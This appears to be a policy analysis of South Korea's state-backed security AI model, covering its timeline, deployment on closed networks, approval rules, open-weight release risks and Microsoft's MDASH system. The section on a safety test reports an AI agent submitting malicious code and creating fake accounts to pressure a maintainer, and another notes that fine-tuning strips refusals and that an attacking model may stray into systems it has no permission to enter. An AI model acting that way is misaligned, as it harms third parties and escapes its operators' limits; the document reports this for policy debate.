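By early December 2026, neither the ministry nor the consortium appears to have announced that any public body had received the security model, even in an early version. On 22 November, 박 of the Electronic Times reported only that development had begun in September and that the interim evaluation would follow in February 2027. According to 장, the consortium had planned to sign its project agreement in September, and it presumably did, since work started that month. A security agency could be testing an early version without publicity, but with less than four weeks of the year left, Bae seems to have had no public example of the use he had promised.

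### The promise and the project calendar

Bae set his year-end deadline on 20 July, which left 164 days. The competition and preparations took the first 60 days. According to 박, the consortium planned to start full development on 18 September, about 15 weeks before the deadline. Its members probably spent some of that time organising, since 김 of ZDNet Korea expected them to divide the work and finish their plan during the five months before the interim evaluation.

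| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2026 | The consortium starts full development |
| By 31 December 2026 | Public bodies start using the model (Bae's promise); the consortium shows early results |
| February 2027 | Interim evaluation, with a Naver Cloud model of about 300 billion parameters |
| June 2027 | Field trials |
| July 2027 | Final evaluation |

The reported calendar does not require the consortium to deliver a model to a public body in 2026. The calendar can be reconciled with Bae's promise in several ways.

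The best-supported interpretation is that he meant a limited first version, as his August report to the cabinet suggests. The consortium's plan to show early results this year fits that. 서 (2026), in *[인터뷰] LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표"* reports that LG CNS aims to demonstrate the model before it is complete, to show how it could help in real security work. A demonstration falls well short of use, because the developer can choose the code and the conditions, and no agency has to rely on the result. LG CNS plans to try its model in telecommunications first and is considering public bodies and finance after that, whereas Bae put the public sector first.

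Another possibility is a separate model, fine-tuned from one of the existing sovereign models, which would take days of computing rather than months. This matches Lee's account of what Bae described in July. But there is no sign that the ministry has asked anyone outside the consortium to build one. LG's half of the project already takes a similar approach, so an early fine-tuned EXAONE could serve as the limited first version.

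The government could also interpret "public sector" broadly enough to include state-owned companies. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and KEPCO KDN are state-owned and already belong to the consortium, so a small pilot at either would not need a new procurement. Bae could fairly call that public-sector use, although it would show little about how the model performs in a ministry or a city office. No such pilot has been reported for 2026.

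The remaining explanation is that the date has slipped. If public bodies first receive the version built for the interim evaluation, they will get it about two months late. If they wait for the finished models, the delay will be about seven months. The most likely outcome in December is a demonstration or a very small pilot, which the government may describe as a first application. That description would be convincing if a named agency had run the model on its own systems and fixed something as a result.

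### The public AI service of 15 December

South Korea's security model is easy to confuse with "AI for all", another government-backed AI service, which launches on 15 December and will offer the public free chatbots built on domestic models. The service appears to come from the "AI for Everyone" programme, which competed with the security project for applicants in August. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) names the developers as teams led by SK Telecom, the telecommunications company KT and the internet company Kakao.

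The service will help people with taxes and government certificates, and will use their location to offer relevant services. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that its technology would be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid services. President Lee justified it partly by the need to keep national data under South Korean control, as supporters of the security model also do. But the launch doesn't count towards the July promise, because the service is for ordinary residents and its tasks are unrelated to finding flaws in government software.

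It may, however, add to the security model's workload. Bae has said that the new services will include agents that connect to government systems. Suppose one of them can fetch tax certificates from the city office's site, and the site still doesn't check who owns each certificate. A resident could ask the chatbot for certificate 1042 and receive a neighbour's, without writing a script or knowing how the site works. Agencies should check their systems before connecting agents to them.

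The government also plans to use sovereign models as the default on its shared administrative network, ZDNet Korea reported in August. Civil servants who draft letters with these models would not be using the security model either. But the plan could make the security model easier to introduce, because an agency network that already runs LG's EXAONE could perhaps run its security version on the same servers.

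### Running the model inside a closed network

Many public bodies work on closed networks, separated from the public internet. If the city office keeps its code and logs on one, it can't simply send them to a model in Naver's data centre, so someone has to install the model inside the network.

The main difficulty is the model's size, because the chips must hold all of its parameters at once. The table shows how much memory the parameters alone would need at two levels of precision. The smallest model listed is a hypothetical lighter version.

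| Parameters | Memory at 8 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 700 billion | 700 GB | 350 GB |
| 300 billion | 300 GB | 150 GB |
| 32 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB |

The largest model would need at least four B200 chips at 8 bits per parameter, and in practice more, because the code or logs it processes also take up memory. The chips in an eight-chip server would cost about 400 million won, based on the 50 million won per chip that Naver's figures imply. Most local governments would struggle to justify that expense, though a nuclear operator can afford it.

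LG CNS acknowledges the problem. Jeon Eun-suk said the company was considering both a lighter model and a service on a domestic cloud. The cloud service would let many agencies share the same chips. The agencies' data would be processed outside their own systems but would stay in South Korea. Bodies that allow no outside connection would need the lighter model on their own equipment.

Developers commonly make a model lighter by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which usually reduces accuracy a little, or by training a much smaller model to imitate the large one, which usually reduces it more. A public body may therefore receive a weaker model than the one the consortium submits for evaluation. Even if the 700-billion-parameter version scored high on CyberGym, the city office would not know how well a 32-billion-parameter version finds flaws. The consortium should test each version it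 intends to install and publish the results.

Isolation also causes trouble after installation. The model can't look up a vulnerability published that morning, and the tools around it can't download new attack signatures, so staff have to bring in each update by an approved route. A closed site may also be unable to release the logs that explain a mistake, so developers may get only a short description of what went wrong, which is much harder to learn from.

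### Network rules and security approval

The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's intelligence agency, is mainly responsible for the security rules for public bodies. These bodies normally need an NIS security review before they introduce a new information system, so the ministry, which is paying for part of the model, can't put it into an agency on its own authority.

For years the security rules relied heavily on separating internal networks from the internet. The government is now moving to the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), which grades information and systems as classified, sensitive or open and sets different controls for each. 박 (2026), in *[긴급 공공 보안진단]〈하〉AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, explains that blocking everything alike no longer works well because agencies also need AI and cloud services. In July, agencies were still unsure where to begin the transition.

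The new grades should make it easier to use AI with open information. The security model is a harder case because its output can be more sensitive than its input. Anyone can view the certificate site's pages, but a list of its unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The office would therefore have to protect the model's reports at a higher grade than some of the material used to produce them. A similar problem arises when the model examines several systems at once, since it could include details from a sensitive system in a report on an open one.

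The NIS set up a National AI Security Centre in February 2025 and now plans to extend its safety evaluation from language models to agents, according to 방 (2026) in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*. This matters because the consortium is building agents. Reviewers mainly need to know what a chatbot might reveal or write, but for an agent they also need to know which commands it can run, which accounts it can use and how staff can stop it. If the NIS has not settled its criteria for agents when the models are ready, agencies may have to wait or use the models only for advice, without access to tools.

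AI-assisted hacking could also bring back stricter rules on network separation. Kim Seung-joo, the Korea University professor who called for a clear aim for the project, asked in a September column whether cutting networks off again is the right response. Stricter separation would strengthen the case for a model that agencies can install themselves, but it would also make that model harder to update.

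### Connecting it to existing tools

Many organisations already have software that monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour and systems that detect or block network intrusions. An approved model would still need these tools to pick out suspicious events and pass them on for investigation, because it could not read everything they record. A large network may log a billion events a day. At 50 tokens per event, that is about 580,000 tokens a second, far more than a single eight-chip server could be expected to handle with a model of this size.

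This makes the model depend on the older tools. If the intrusion detector at the city office doesn't flag a resident's account that downloads certificates one after another, the model may never receive those log entries. Sending the model a small random sample of ordinary traffic as well would help, but each sample uses computing time and could cause new false alarms.

The attacking model needs the source code, and an agency may not have all of it. If a contractor built the certificate site, the agency may have only the finished program, or it may lack the right to give the code to an outside tool. The agency should settle this with the contractor before installing the model. Their contract may also specify who has to repair any flaws and who pays.

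The office must then decide what the model may do. LG CNS plans to give it as few permissions as possible, run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), monitor its behaviour and require human approval for high-risk actions. For the certificate site, a sensible starting point would be to let the model read the code and attack a test copy, but not log in to the live site as a real resident. At a power station, even a harmless-looking request can disturb old control equipment, so nearly all testing would have to be done on copies.

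### Checking and repairing what it finds

Approving a model's action is different from checking its findings. An engineer can safely approve a test on a copy of the site without knowing whether the flaw is real, but someone still has to confirm the result afterwards, judge how serious it is and discard any false alarms. Approval can also become a formality. If staff receive 200 requests a day, they will soon start clicking "yes" without reading them.

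The process is most likely to stall at the repair stage. Adding the missing ownership check to the certificate site might take one line of code, but the office first has to establish who may legitimately download someone else's certificate, such as a parent, guardian or accountant. A hasty repair could lock these people out. The contractor then has to test the change, the office has to approve it, and someone has to install it and confirm that the attack no longer works. An operator of industrial equipment may have to wait for the next maintenance shutdown to install a repair.

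Finding flaws faster does not speed up any of these steps. Suppose a public body learns of 10 serious flaws a month and its contractors can repair 12, so it has hardly any backlog. If the model raises confirmed flaws to 40 a month and repairs stay at 12, the backlog grows by 28 a month and reaches 168 after six months. A model twice as good at finding flaws would only lengthen the backlog, unless it also helped staff choose which 12 to repair first.

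The first months would probably be the worst. A body's existing software contains a limited number of old flaws, so new discoveries should slow once the model has found most of those it can detect. The model can also write many of the repairs. In the example, contractors who used it to raise their output to 45 repairs a month would start to clear the backlog, but testing, approval and installation would soon limit the pace.

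A long list of known flaws is dangerous because anyone who steals it can use it to plan an attack. Looking for flaws is still worthwhile, since attackers with AI can find many of the same ones. A public body could restrict access to the list and reduce the risk until the flaws are fixed, for instance by limiting how many certificates one account can download in an hour. It could also run the model on one system at a time, at a pace its engineers can keep up with.

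The government's plan for KISA's vulnerability management centre also covered managing patches, or software repairs. 김, who heads the security company Naru Security, mentions this in a November column that criticises the public debate since Mythos for concentrating on vulnerabilities. KISA mainly serves the private sector, so a public body may not be able to rely on the centre to follow up a repair.

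The column's title contrasts fast, noisy hacking with quiet, dangerous hacking, which points to a limit of the plan for 2026. An intruder with an employee's stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. He can log in, read files slowly and look much like the employee. Even if the city office repaired every flaw the attacking model found, it would still need the defending model, or another good detection system, to notice him.

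### The field trials

The consortium plans to test the models in seven fields, according to ZDNet Korea, which does not list the individual sites. The table therefore lists the members that seem best placed to take part in each field, based on what they do.

| Field | Likely participants | Public body involved |
|---|---|---|
| Power | KEPCO KDN, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power | Yes |
| Finance | Financial Security Institute | Partly: it serves the financial industry |
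| Science and technology | Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI) | Yes |
| Telecommunications | LG Uplus | No |
| Semiconductors | No chip manufacturer among the members | Unknown |
| Defence | Korea Aerospace Industries | Unknown |
| Aerospace | Korea Aerospace Industries | Unknown |

The seven fields do not include public administration. The trials could show how well the models work on power systems and research networks, which are valuable targets, but no ministry or local government would learn whether they work on its own software. One of the nine organisations cooperating from outside the consortium might fill this gap and the similar gap in semiconductors.

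The sites will need different tests. A power company could let the defending model read a copy of its logs while its analysts work as usual, then compare what each detected. This is fairly safe because the model can't block anything. But a month of real logs may contain no serious attack, so the company would also need a red team to stage some without warning the analysts. KISTI, which runs a supercomputer and a research network, could have the attacking model examine software its own staff maintain, then count how many of the findings the staff confirmed and fixed.

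The developers will have only a few weeks between the trials and the final evaluation to learn from seven very different fields. Kim Jin-hwi of Naver Cloud said that trials were the company's highest priority and that it was preparing the models for immediate use when the project ends. For that to happen, the sites would have to arrange equipment, approval and access to data well before June. They could do a test run with the 300-billion-parameter model once it is ready for the interim evaluation, which would at least reveal problems with installation and permissions in time to fix them.

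## Releasing an attack-capable model openly

The consortium plans to publish its work in July 2027, the month of the final evaluation, and to let anyone use it, including commercially. LG is training one of the two models mainly to attack systems. South Korean security companies could then build on that model, but so could attackers, and nobody could take it back. By contrast, Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations.

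### What the consortium would publish

Han says the licence is Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive in common use. It lets anyone copy, change and sell the licensed work if they keep the copyright notices and mark their changes. The permission is permanent and covers every kind of use. This would be a big step for LG, which published several earlier versions of EXAONE under licences that barred commercial use.

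Han writes that "the developed model" will be released, while Financial News writes "models". The difference may again come from translation. The plan is probably to release both models, since no report mentions holding back the attacking one.

The size of the released model is less clear. The consortium could publish all 700 billion parameters or only a lighter version. Financial News' *Naver Cloud, Free Commercial Release of Inference Model* (2025) describes an earlier release of a lighter model, a 14-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X that companies could use for free. A small company could run a model of that size on one chip, while the full-size models need an expensive eight-chip server. But a lighter version would probably be worse at security work.

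The consortium has not said whether it will publish the harness too. Tencent's harness raised GLM-5.1's CyberGym score by 15 points, so the parameters alone would be only part of a working system, though users could add their own harness. The training data from power companies and the financial sector will almost certainly stay private. Without it, people could run and modify the models but could not rebuild them, so the release would be open-weight rather than fully open source.

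### What companies would gain

According to 최, the ministry wants a model that companies and institutions can use for different services, from finding vulnerabilities to responding automatically to intrusions. A security company with a few dozen employees can't train such a model itself, and it may not get the access to American models that its foreign competitors have. With published parameters, it could fine-tune the model on its own attack records and sell the result without paying royalties. It would also depend less on Naver Cloud, because another company could host the same model if Naver raised its prices or lost interest.

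Small businesses that only want protection would benefit less directly, since most could not afford the server. The consortium plans to offer them free checks for vulnerabilities and attacks. It will also give small security companies ready-made agents, along with tools for connecting the models to their own software, and help them sell the resulting products through Naver Cloud's online marketplace. Kim Jin-hwi told Han that these companies have few staff and struggle with sales. The help could be valuable, but Naver Cloud could provide all of it from its own servers without publishing anything.

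Publication would also let outsiders repeat the CyberGym test, count false alarms on South Korean software, or look for secrets that a model has memorised. These checks are weaker than inspecting ordinary open-source software, because nobody can read a model's parameters as they would read code. They would still help, because members of the consortium are evaluating their own models.

Defenders of release can also argue that attackers can already download a good model. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government review of open models, uses this measure and notes that the balance may shift as AI develops. GLM-5.3 scores well above LG's lower target on CyberGym. If LG's model barely met that target, an attacker would have little reason to prefer it for general work.

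The argument weakens as the models become more capable. Some consortium members want to lead the world on the benchmarks, and a model that did so might give attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere. The consortium announced that it would release the models ten months before anyone could know how good they would be.

### What attackers would gain

A company that runs its model as an online service can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses these controls when it publishes the parameters. The model may still refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but further training can remove this behavior.

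*On the Consideration of AI Openness* (2025) tested how easily this happens, using South Korean criminal law. The researchers wrote 200 questions and answers about crimes, based on 200 court precedents. After being fine-tuned on them, widely used open models gave detailed advice on committing crimes. Such fine-tuning takes little computation. If each example had 1,000 tokens, one B200 chip could do the arithmetic for a model with 40 billion active parameters in a little over a minute, though the user would need many more chips to hold the whole model in memory.

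Developers can make a published model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, since adding the missing knowledge takes more work than removing the model's refusals. LG can't do this with the attacking model, because it is being built to be good at attacking.

Releasing the models openly probably adds the most risk where their training data covers things that foreign models' data doesn't. That data will include records from South Korean infrastructure operators and local experts' attempts to break into systems. If this makes the attacking model unusually good with South Korean software, a North Korean group could gain more from it than from a stronger Chinese model. Before publishing the model, the consortium should compare it with the best open one on South Korean software as well as on CyberGym.

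The consortium also can't assume that the defending model is safe to release, because an attacker with a copy could privately test an intrusion against it until it raised no alarm. In the certificate example, the attacker could work out how slowly account 8831 must download other people's certificates to go unnoticed. An agency that had fine-tuned the model on its own logs, or used other detectors alongside it, would be less exposed.

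The timing of the release also matters. The code of South Korea's e-government framework is public, and two people who run the same model on the same code will find many of the same flaws. Field trials are due only a month before the release, but public bodies may need much longer to repair the flaws they find. Unless they get the attacking model well before everyone else, attackers could exploit those flaws before they are repaired.

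### Evidence of misuse so far

Attackers have already used open models, though few cases are publicly documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LAMEHUG that used Qwen 2.5-Coder, a Chinese open model, to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open models, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

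The best-documented AI-run attack campaign of 2025 involved a closed model. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could report this because the attackers were using its service. When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they do, so misuse of open models is probably underreported.

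People in the South Korean AI industry raised this problem on the day applications for the project closed. They told ZDNet Korea that OpenAI and Anthropic can trace misuse through their records, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records. An attacker who downloads a model also needs only enough chips to run it, not to train one, which could help groups such as North Korea's. They wanted the government to develop ways to detect and trace attacks that use open models. They were thinking mainly of Chinese models, but an openly released South Korean model could be used in the same way.

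Open models are also getting better and cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost, and that security researchers feared it would make hacking easier. The US government's assessment was less favourable, rating GLM-5.2's cyber abilities close to those of a closed model released four months earlier. GLM-5.3 has since matched Fable 5 on CyberGym but remains far behind it at turning flaws into attacks. Open models seem to trail closed ones by months on common tasks and by longer on the hardest ones.

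Lee Sang-jun, technology chief of consortium member Jiran Security, told ZDNet Korea in July that attackers would get a Mythos-class model sooner or later. If he is right, withholding the South Korean model would delay the harm but not prevent it. The delay would still be valuable if public bodies used it to repair their software.

### An attack during a safety test

A capable agent can also cause harm that its operator doesn't intend. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, Mythos 5 took unapproved actions in 19 of 122 runs, and 17 cases involved fake identities.

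Anyone who removed the safeguards from a published model and connected it to the internet would recreate the conditions of that test. LG's model will probably be less capable than Mythos 5, so it could do less damage. But a small security company checking a client's website could still find that its agent had attacked the client's supplier.

LG's training method could make this more or less likely. If the checking program rewards the attacking model whenever it obtains someone else's certificate, the model may learn to use any route that works, including through systems it has no permission to enter. The program should therefore penalise actions outside the agreed target. The consortium could also test how often the finished model stays within its limits, which neither CyberGym nor ExCyTIn-Bench measures, and publish the result with the model.

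### What South Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, does not require developers to get approval before publishing a model. Its main safety duties apply to very large systems, which the implementing decree defines as those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The developer of such a system must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer reports the results to the science minister, who would be supervising a project that his own ministry supports.

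The security models will almost certainly stay below the threshold. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 40 billion active parameters would have to train on about 417 trillion tokens to reach it:

```
10^26 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 4.17 × 10^14 tokens
```

The threshold is about 28 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Naver Cloud's 4,000 chips would need about 14 months of uninterrupted training at 30 per cent utilisation to reach it. LG would have to count EXAONE's original training as well as the new security training, but the total is unlikely to come near the threshold. Because the threshold measures computation rather than what a model can do, a specialised hacking model can fall below it while a larger, less dangerous chatbot does not.

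The Act also has a category of high-impact AI, which covers systems used in ways that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy supply and nuclear facilities. A defending model that can block traffic inside a power station might qualify, while one that only reads the code of a city website probably would not. Companies that provide high-impact systems must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. These duties would affect a company that sells the model to a power station, but not a foreign attacker who downloads it. The fines are also small, at up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year.

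The Act exempts AI that organisations develop and use only for national defence or security. A version built solely for an intelligence agency might qualify, but the published models could not, because anyone would be free to use them for business.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute could test the models before publication. It opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, to study AI risks and develop ways to evaluate them. The Safety Institute does not license models, so it could advise against a release but not forbid it. 장 does not mention the Safety Institute among the bodies that will evaluate the security model.

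### Staged access

OpenAI gives verified defenders access to its cybersecurity models without publishing them. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its specialised model in May. Applicants must identify their organisation, explain their professional use, and answer follow-up questions even after they gain access. OpenAI concedes that this can't stop all misuse, but expects it to reduce the risk alongside its other safeguards.

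The consortium could offer a similar service or give the parameters to vetted organisations under contract. The table compares these options with publication.

| | Online service for vetted users | Parameters supplied under contract | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on a closed network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer can detect misuse | Often | Rarely | No |
| Developer can withdraw access | Yes | Only if no copy has leaked | No |
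| Companies can start without approval | No | No | Yes |

The consortium could first provide the models under contract to public bodies with closed networks, and through Naver Cloud to small security companies. It could then publish the attacking model after public bodies have had time to make repairs. A stronger open model might be available by then, in which case publication would add little risk beyond the model's knowledge of South Korean systems. If LG's model were clearly ahead of the available open models, the consortium could wait longer. A short delay only to improve safeguards, like the two weeks Z.ai took before publishing GLM-5.3, would help less because users can remove the safeguards.

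A slow or strict vetting process would recreate the unequal access that the project is meant to reduce, this time with a South Korean body deciding who gets the model. KISA could probably do the vetting, since it already works with private companies, but it would need staff for it. Copies of the model could also leak. Lee Sang-jun said attackers were now targeting security companies themselves, and each vetted company that held the parameters would be another place to steal them from.

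A published model also needs maintenance. One industry source told ZDNet Korea that the government should continuously operate, update and distribute a foundation model rather than see it merely as an asset. The operator of an online service can switch all users to a better version at once, but downloaded copies stay as they are until their owners replace them. The follow-on project planned for 2027 could pay for new versions, although the ministry has not said whether the project will cover the public release.

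## One national model or many models combined

The main dispute over the plan is about its purpose. Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, asks whether the government wants to own a South Korean security model or to have the best defence against attackers, whatever AI they use. If it wants the best defence, he argues, a system that can combine and replace domestic and foreign models matters more than any single model.

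### Kim's question

Kim made his argument in a ZDNet Korea column on 4 September, the day after the ministry chose Naver Cloud. He compares a home-built security model to the principle that a country should be able to defend itself. He finds the present policy natural if the aim is to own such a model, but says the model must compete with the world's best in real security work.

Defence depends on how well defenders combine commercial models, open models and existing security tools to find, analyse and verify flaws, so no single model has to be the best at everything. Kim compares the choice to that of a football club, which can train one domestic player to world class in his position or build the best team by giving roles to good players from several countries. He says today's best model may not be the best in six months, and a defence tied to one model weakens as that model falls behind.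 He also told the Electronic Times that a project aiming for the world's best security AI should not restrict itself to a particular sovereign model.

Kim still considers a domestic model essential for national-security secrets and for times when foreign AI is unavailable. He disagrees with the ministry mainly about how to divide limited chips and money.

The state could divide few of the security project's chips among several models, because most of them belong to Naver Cloud, which decides how to use them. Kim's question matters more for the follow-on project planned for 2027, and most of all for the frontier programme, in which the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won.

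### How MDASH works

Kim's example is MDASH, a system that Microsoft uses to look for flaws in Windows and its other products, and that some customers are testing. It has more than 100 specialised agents, which run on several AI models and work in five stages. Microsoft explains them with examples from Windows, but the city office's certificate site can illustrate them too:

1. In the "prepare" stage, the system indexes the code, studies past changes and maps the places an attacker could reach, such as the download page.
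2. In the "scan" stage, auditor agents read the code and list suspected flaws with their evidence. One might report that the program returns any certificate a visitor requests.
3. In the "validate" stage, other agents debate each finding. One might object that another file checks ownership, and would then have to show where.
4. In the "dedupe" stage, the system merges reports of the same flaw.
5. In the "prove" stage, an agent tries to trigger the flaw, where the type of flaw allows it. Here it could log in as one resident and request another's certificate.

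The system uses a leading model for the hardest reasoning, a smaller and cheaper one for much of the debating, and a second leading model for an independent opinion. If one model reports a flaw and another can't refute it, the system treats the finding as more credible. Experts can add plugins with knowledge that the models lack. Microsoft, for example, wrote a plugin that builds the specially formed log files needed to trigger flaws in one Windows component.

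Microsoft says that testing a new model takes one configuration change, and that plugins and settings carry over. This is what Kim means by a system that does not depend on a particular model.

### What Microsoft measured

MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a device driver, with no false alarms in that run. The driver's code had never been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. When Microsoft ran the system on old versions of two Windows components, MDASH found 96 per cent of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other.

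Microsoft ran these tests itself on a product it intends to sell, and one driver is a small sample for measuring false alarms. The 16 new Windows vulnerabilities that researchers found with MDASH, four of them critical, are better evidence because Microsoft had to repair them.

On CyberGym, MDASH scored 88.45 per cent in May and 96.5 per cent in June. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) attributes the rise to improvements in the software around the models, since the team kept the models the same for the comparison. That supports Kim's view, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the June score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the one in the task. If the May score used a stricter rule, part of the rise comes from the change in scoring.

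The rule makes a large difference. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, give three scores for a later version of the system:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent causes any crash | 96% |
| At least one of the agent's inputs triggers the flaw in the task | 90.4% |
| The one input the agent finally chooses triggers that flaw | 86.3% |

Microsoft's chart compares MDASH's highest score with those of four rivals, which range from 83.2 to 85.6 per cent. If the rivals were scored under the strictest rule, MDASH's lead over the best of them under that same rule is less than one point.

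In June the system failed 52 of the 1,507 tasks. It did not produce a working proof in 34 and never found the intended flaw in eight. Debate between agents saves engineers' time, but in the other ten tasks the agents dismissed a real flaw as a false alarm.

Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 failures. MDASH solved 19 when GPT-5.5 was among the models looking for flaws, and 23 when a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 also built the proofs. GPT-5.5 described exactly how the program could reach a flaw where the older models had produced only speculation. A good system gets more out of its models, but a stronger model still helps a great deal on the hardest cases.

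### The specialised model inside the system

In July Microsoft added its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. It has 137 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active at a time, and Microsoft fine-tuned it from an existing coding model. Suleyman and Gallot say it can handle up to 90 per cent of MDASH's tasks, leaving the hardest 10 per cent to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The new combination costs half as much as the previous one, which used only OpenAI models.

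Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), credits the new specialist model with raising MDASH's CyberGym score from 88.4 to 95.95 per cent. This is misleading, because MDASH had already reached 96.5 per cent in June without it. The new model made the system cheaper and left its accuracy about the same.

On its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is weak at building attacks. It scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, the benchmark on which GLM 5.3 solved 130 tasks. This may be partly because it was trained to avoid offensive work. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests attacks on web applications and is a closer match for an attack on the certificate site.

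The size of Microsoft's model is encouraging for South Korea. Even the version that Naver Cloud plans for the February evaluation, with about 300 billion parameters, is more than twice as large. At 8 bits per parameter, a model the size of Microsoft's would take up 137 gigabytes and fit on one B200 chip, with limited memory left for the code it examines. A public body with a closed network could afford one chip much more easily than an eight-chip server.

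The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* points out a drawback, which is that Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for the hardest tenth of the work. Microsoft has little reason to fear that Washington will cut it off from an American supplier, but a South Korean agency with the same design might lose GPT-5.4 overnight. Kim's preferred system therefore needs a strong domestic or downloaded model in reserve, and the quality of that model determines how well the system works in a crisis.

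### The defenders' answers

Bae defends domestic AI as a matter of national security. He said a country without its own AI ends up depending on someone else, in remarks that Financial News reported in June. In July he asked whether South Koreans could keep using today's services if those services suddenly stopped, or if the price rose 20-fold or 100-fold, as 서 reports.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety measures could catch up, and several other AI leaders agreed. Bae replied that South Korea could not slow down because it was still trying to catch up. According to iNews24, he named the security model among the projects he would continue and said that safeguards had to advance just as quickly.

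Jeon Eun-suk of LG CNS gives a similar defence. She said that it would be nice to trust other countries to help, but that South Korea needs a weapon of its own and efficiency can't be the only standard for security.

These are good answers to someone who wants no domestic model at all, but Kim doesn't hold that position. Bae's point about price even supports Kim's case, since an agency that can switch between suppliers depends less on any one of them. A domestic model would protect against the worse case, in which all the foreign suppliers raised their prices or withdrew together.

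Naver Cloud comes closer to answering Kim. Its executives also stress use in a national crisis, but Sung Nak-ho told 장 that the company is building a complete security solution as well as a model. The consortium's design, with its agents, harness and two models, has much in common with MDASH. The main difference is that both models belong to the consortium.

Neither Naver Cloud nor LG CNS appears to have said whether the harness will accept other developers' models. The ministry could settle much of the dispute by requiring that it does in the follow-on project. An agency could then examine public code with the best foreign model and keep secret material on a domestic one. If the agency lost access to the foreign model, it would lose some performance but could keep its tools and methods. Naver Cloud would prefer customers to use its own models, though it could still earn money by hosting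 others.

### Whether the project starts too late

Lee Yong-jun of Far East University and others regret the late start. 김 also reports scepticism about spending ten months on development while large technology companies keep releasing security models.

The ministry's figures partly support this worry. Eom Yeol, who heads its AI policy office, said in November that frontier AI was advancing faster than expected and that this was the last good chance to catch up. According to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*, he said the best South Korean model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for the best American model and 60 for the best Chinese one. Bae had given the cabinet the same South Korean score in August, so either it had not risen in almost three months or Eom was using an old figure.

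Lee answers his own objection by arguing that South Korea has a niche. State-backed hackers from North Korea, China and Russia concentrate on the country, and a domestic model could learn from their attacks. It could also specialise in protecting the semiconductor, energy and defence industries from attacks and leaks of confidential information. Lee also hopes the project will train new specialists in AI security, which would be useful even if the models perform worse than hoped.

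Specialising looks most promising in energy, where the consortium includes the nuclear operator and the power company's IT subsidiary. For defence, it has an aircraft manufacturer. It has no chip manufacturer, so it may lack the data to specialise in semiconductors. Most of this industry knowledge, like the records of North Korean attacks, would help more with recognising intrusions than with finding flaws.

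How much the late start matters depends on which of Kim's aims the government chooses. It is a serious handicap for a model meant to lead the world. It matters less for a reserve model, which only has to be better than anything else an agency can run on its own servers. Even that standard is rising quickly, because the competition includes each new open model from China.

### What else the government could do

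The government has three main alternatives and is already pursuing two of them. Their value depends on whether South Korea has access to foreign models. It could lose access if the United States withdrew its companies' services or if Chinese developers stopped publishing new models.

| Option | While foreign access is open | If foreign access closes |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access to American models | The strongest models, on the supplier's terms | No further use, but earlier findings and repairs keep their value |
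| Adapting an existing open model | Good performance on domestic servers, with new versions as they appear | The downloaded version still works but falls behind |
| A Mythos-class programme | Nothing at first, then perhaps a model close to China's best | The strongest domestic reserve, once it exists |
| The consortium's security model | A tool for data that can't go abroad | A specialised reserve, probably from 2027 |

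The ministry began negotiating in May. The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* reports that the ministry asked Anthropic to share information about vulnerabilities. It was also seeking access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the same newspaper's *AI Security Sovereignty Shaken by 'Mythos Shock'*. Negotiated access costs little and gives the best results while it lasts. Washington can end the access, but South Korea would keep any flaw reports it had already received. It therefore makes sense to examine the most important systems first and repair them quickly.

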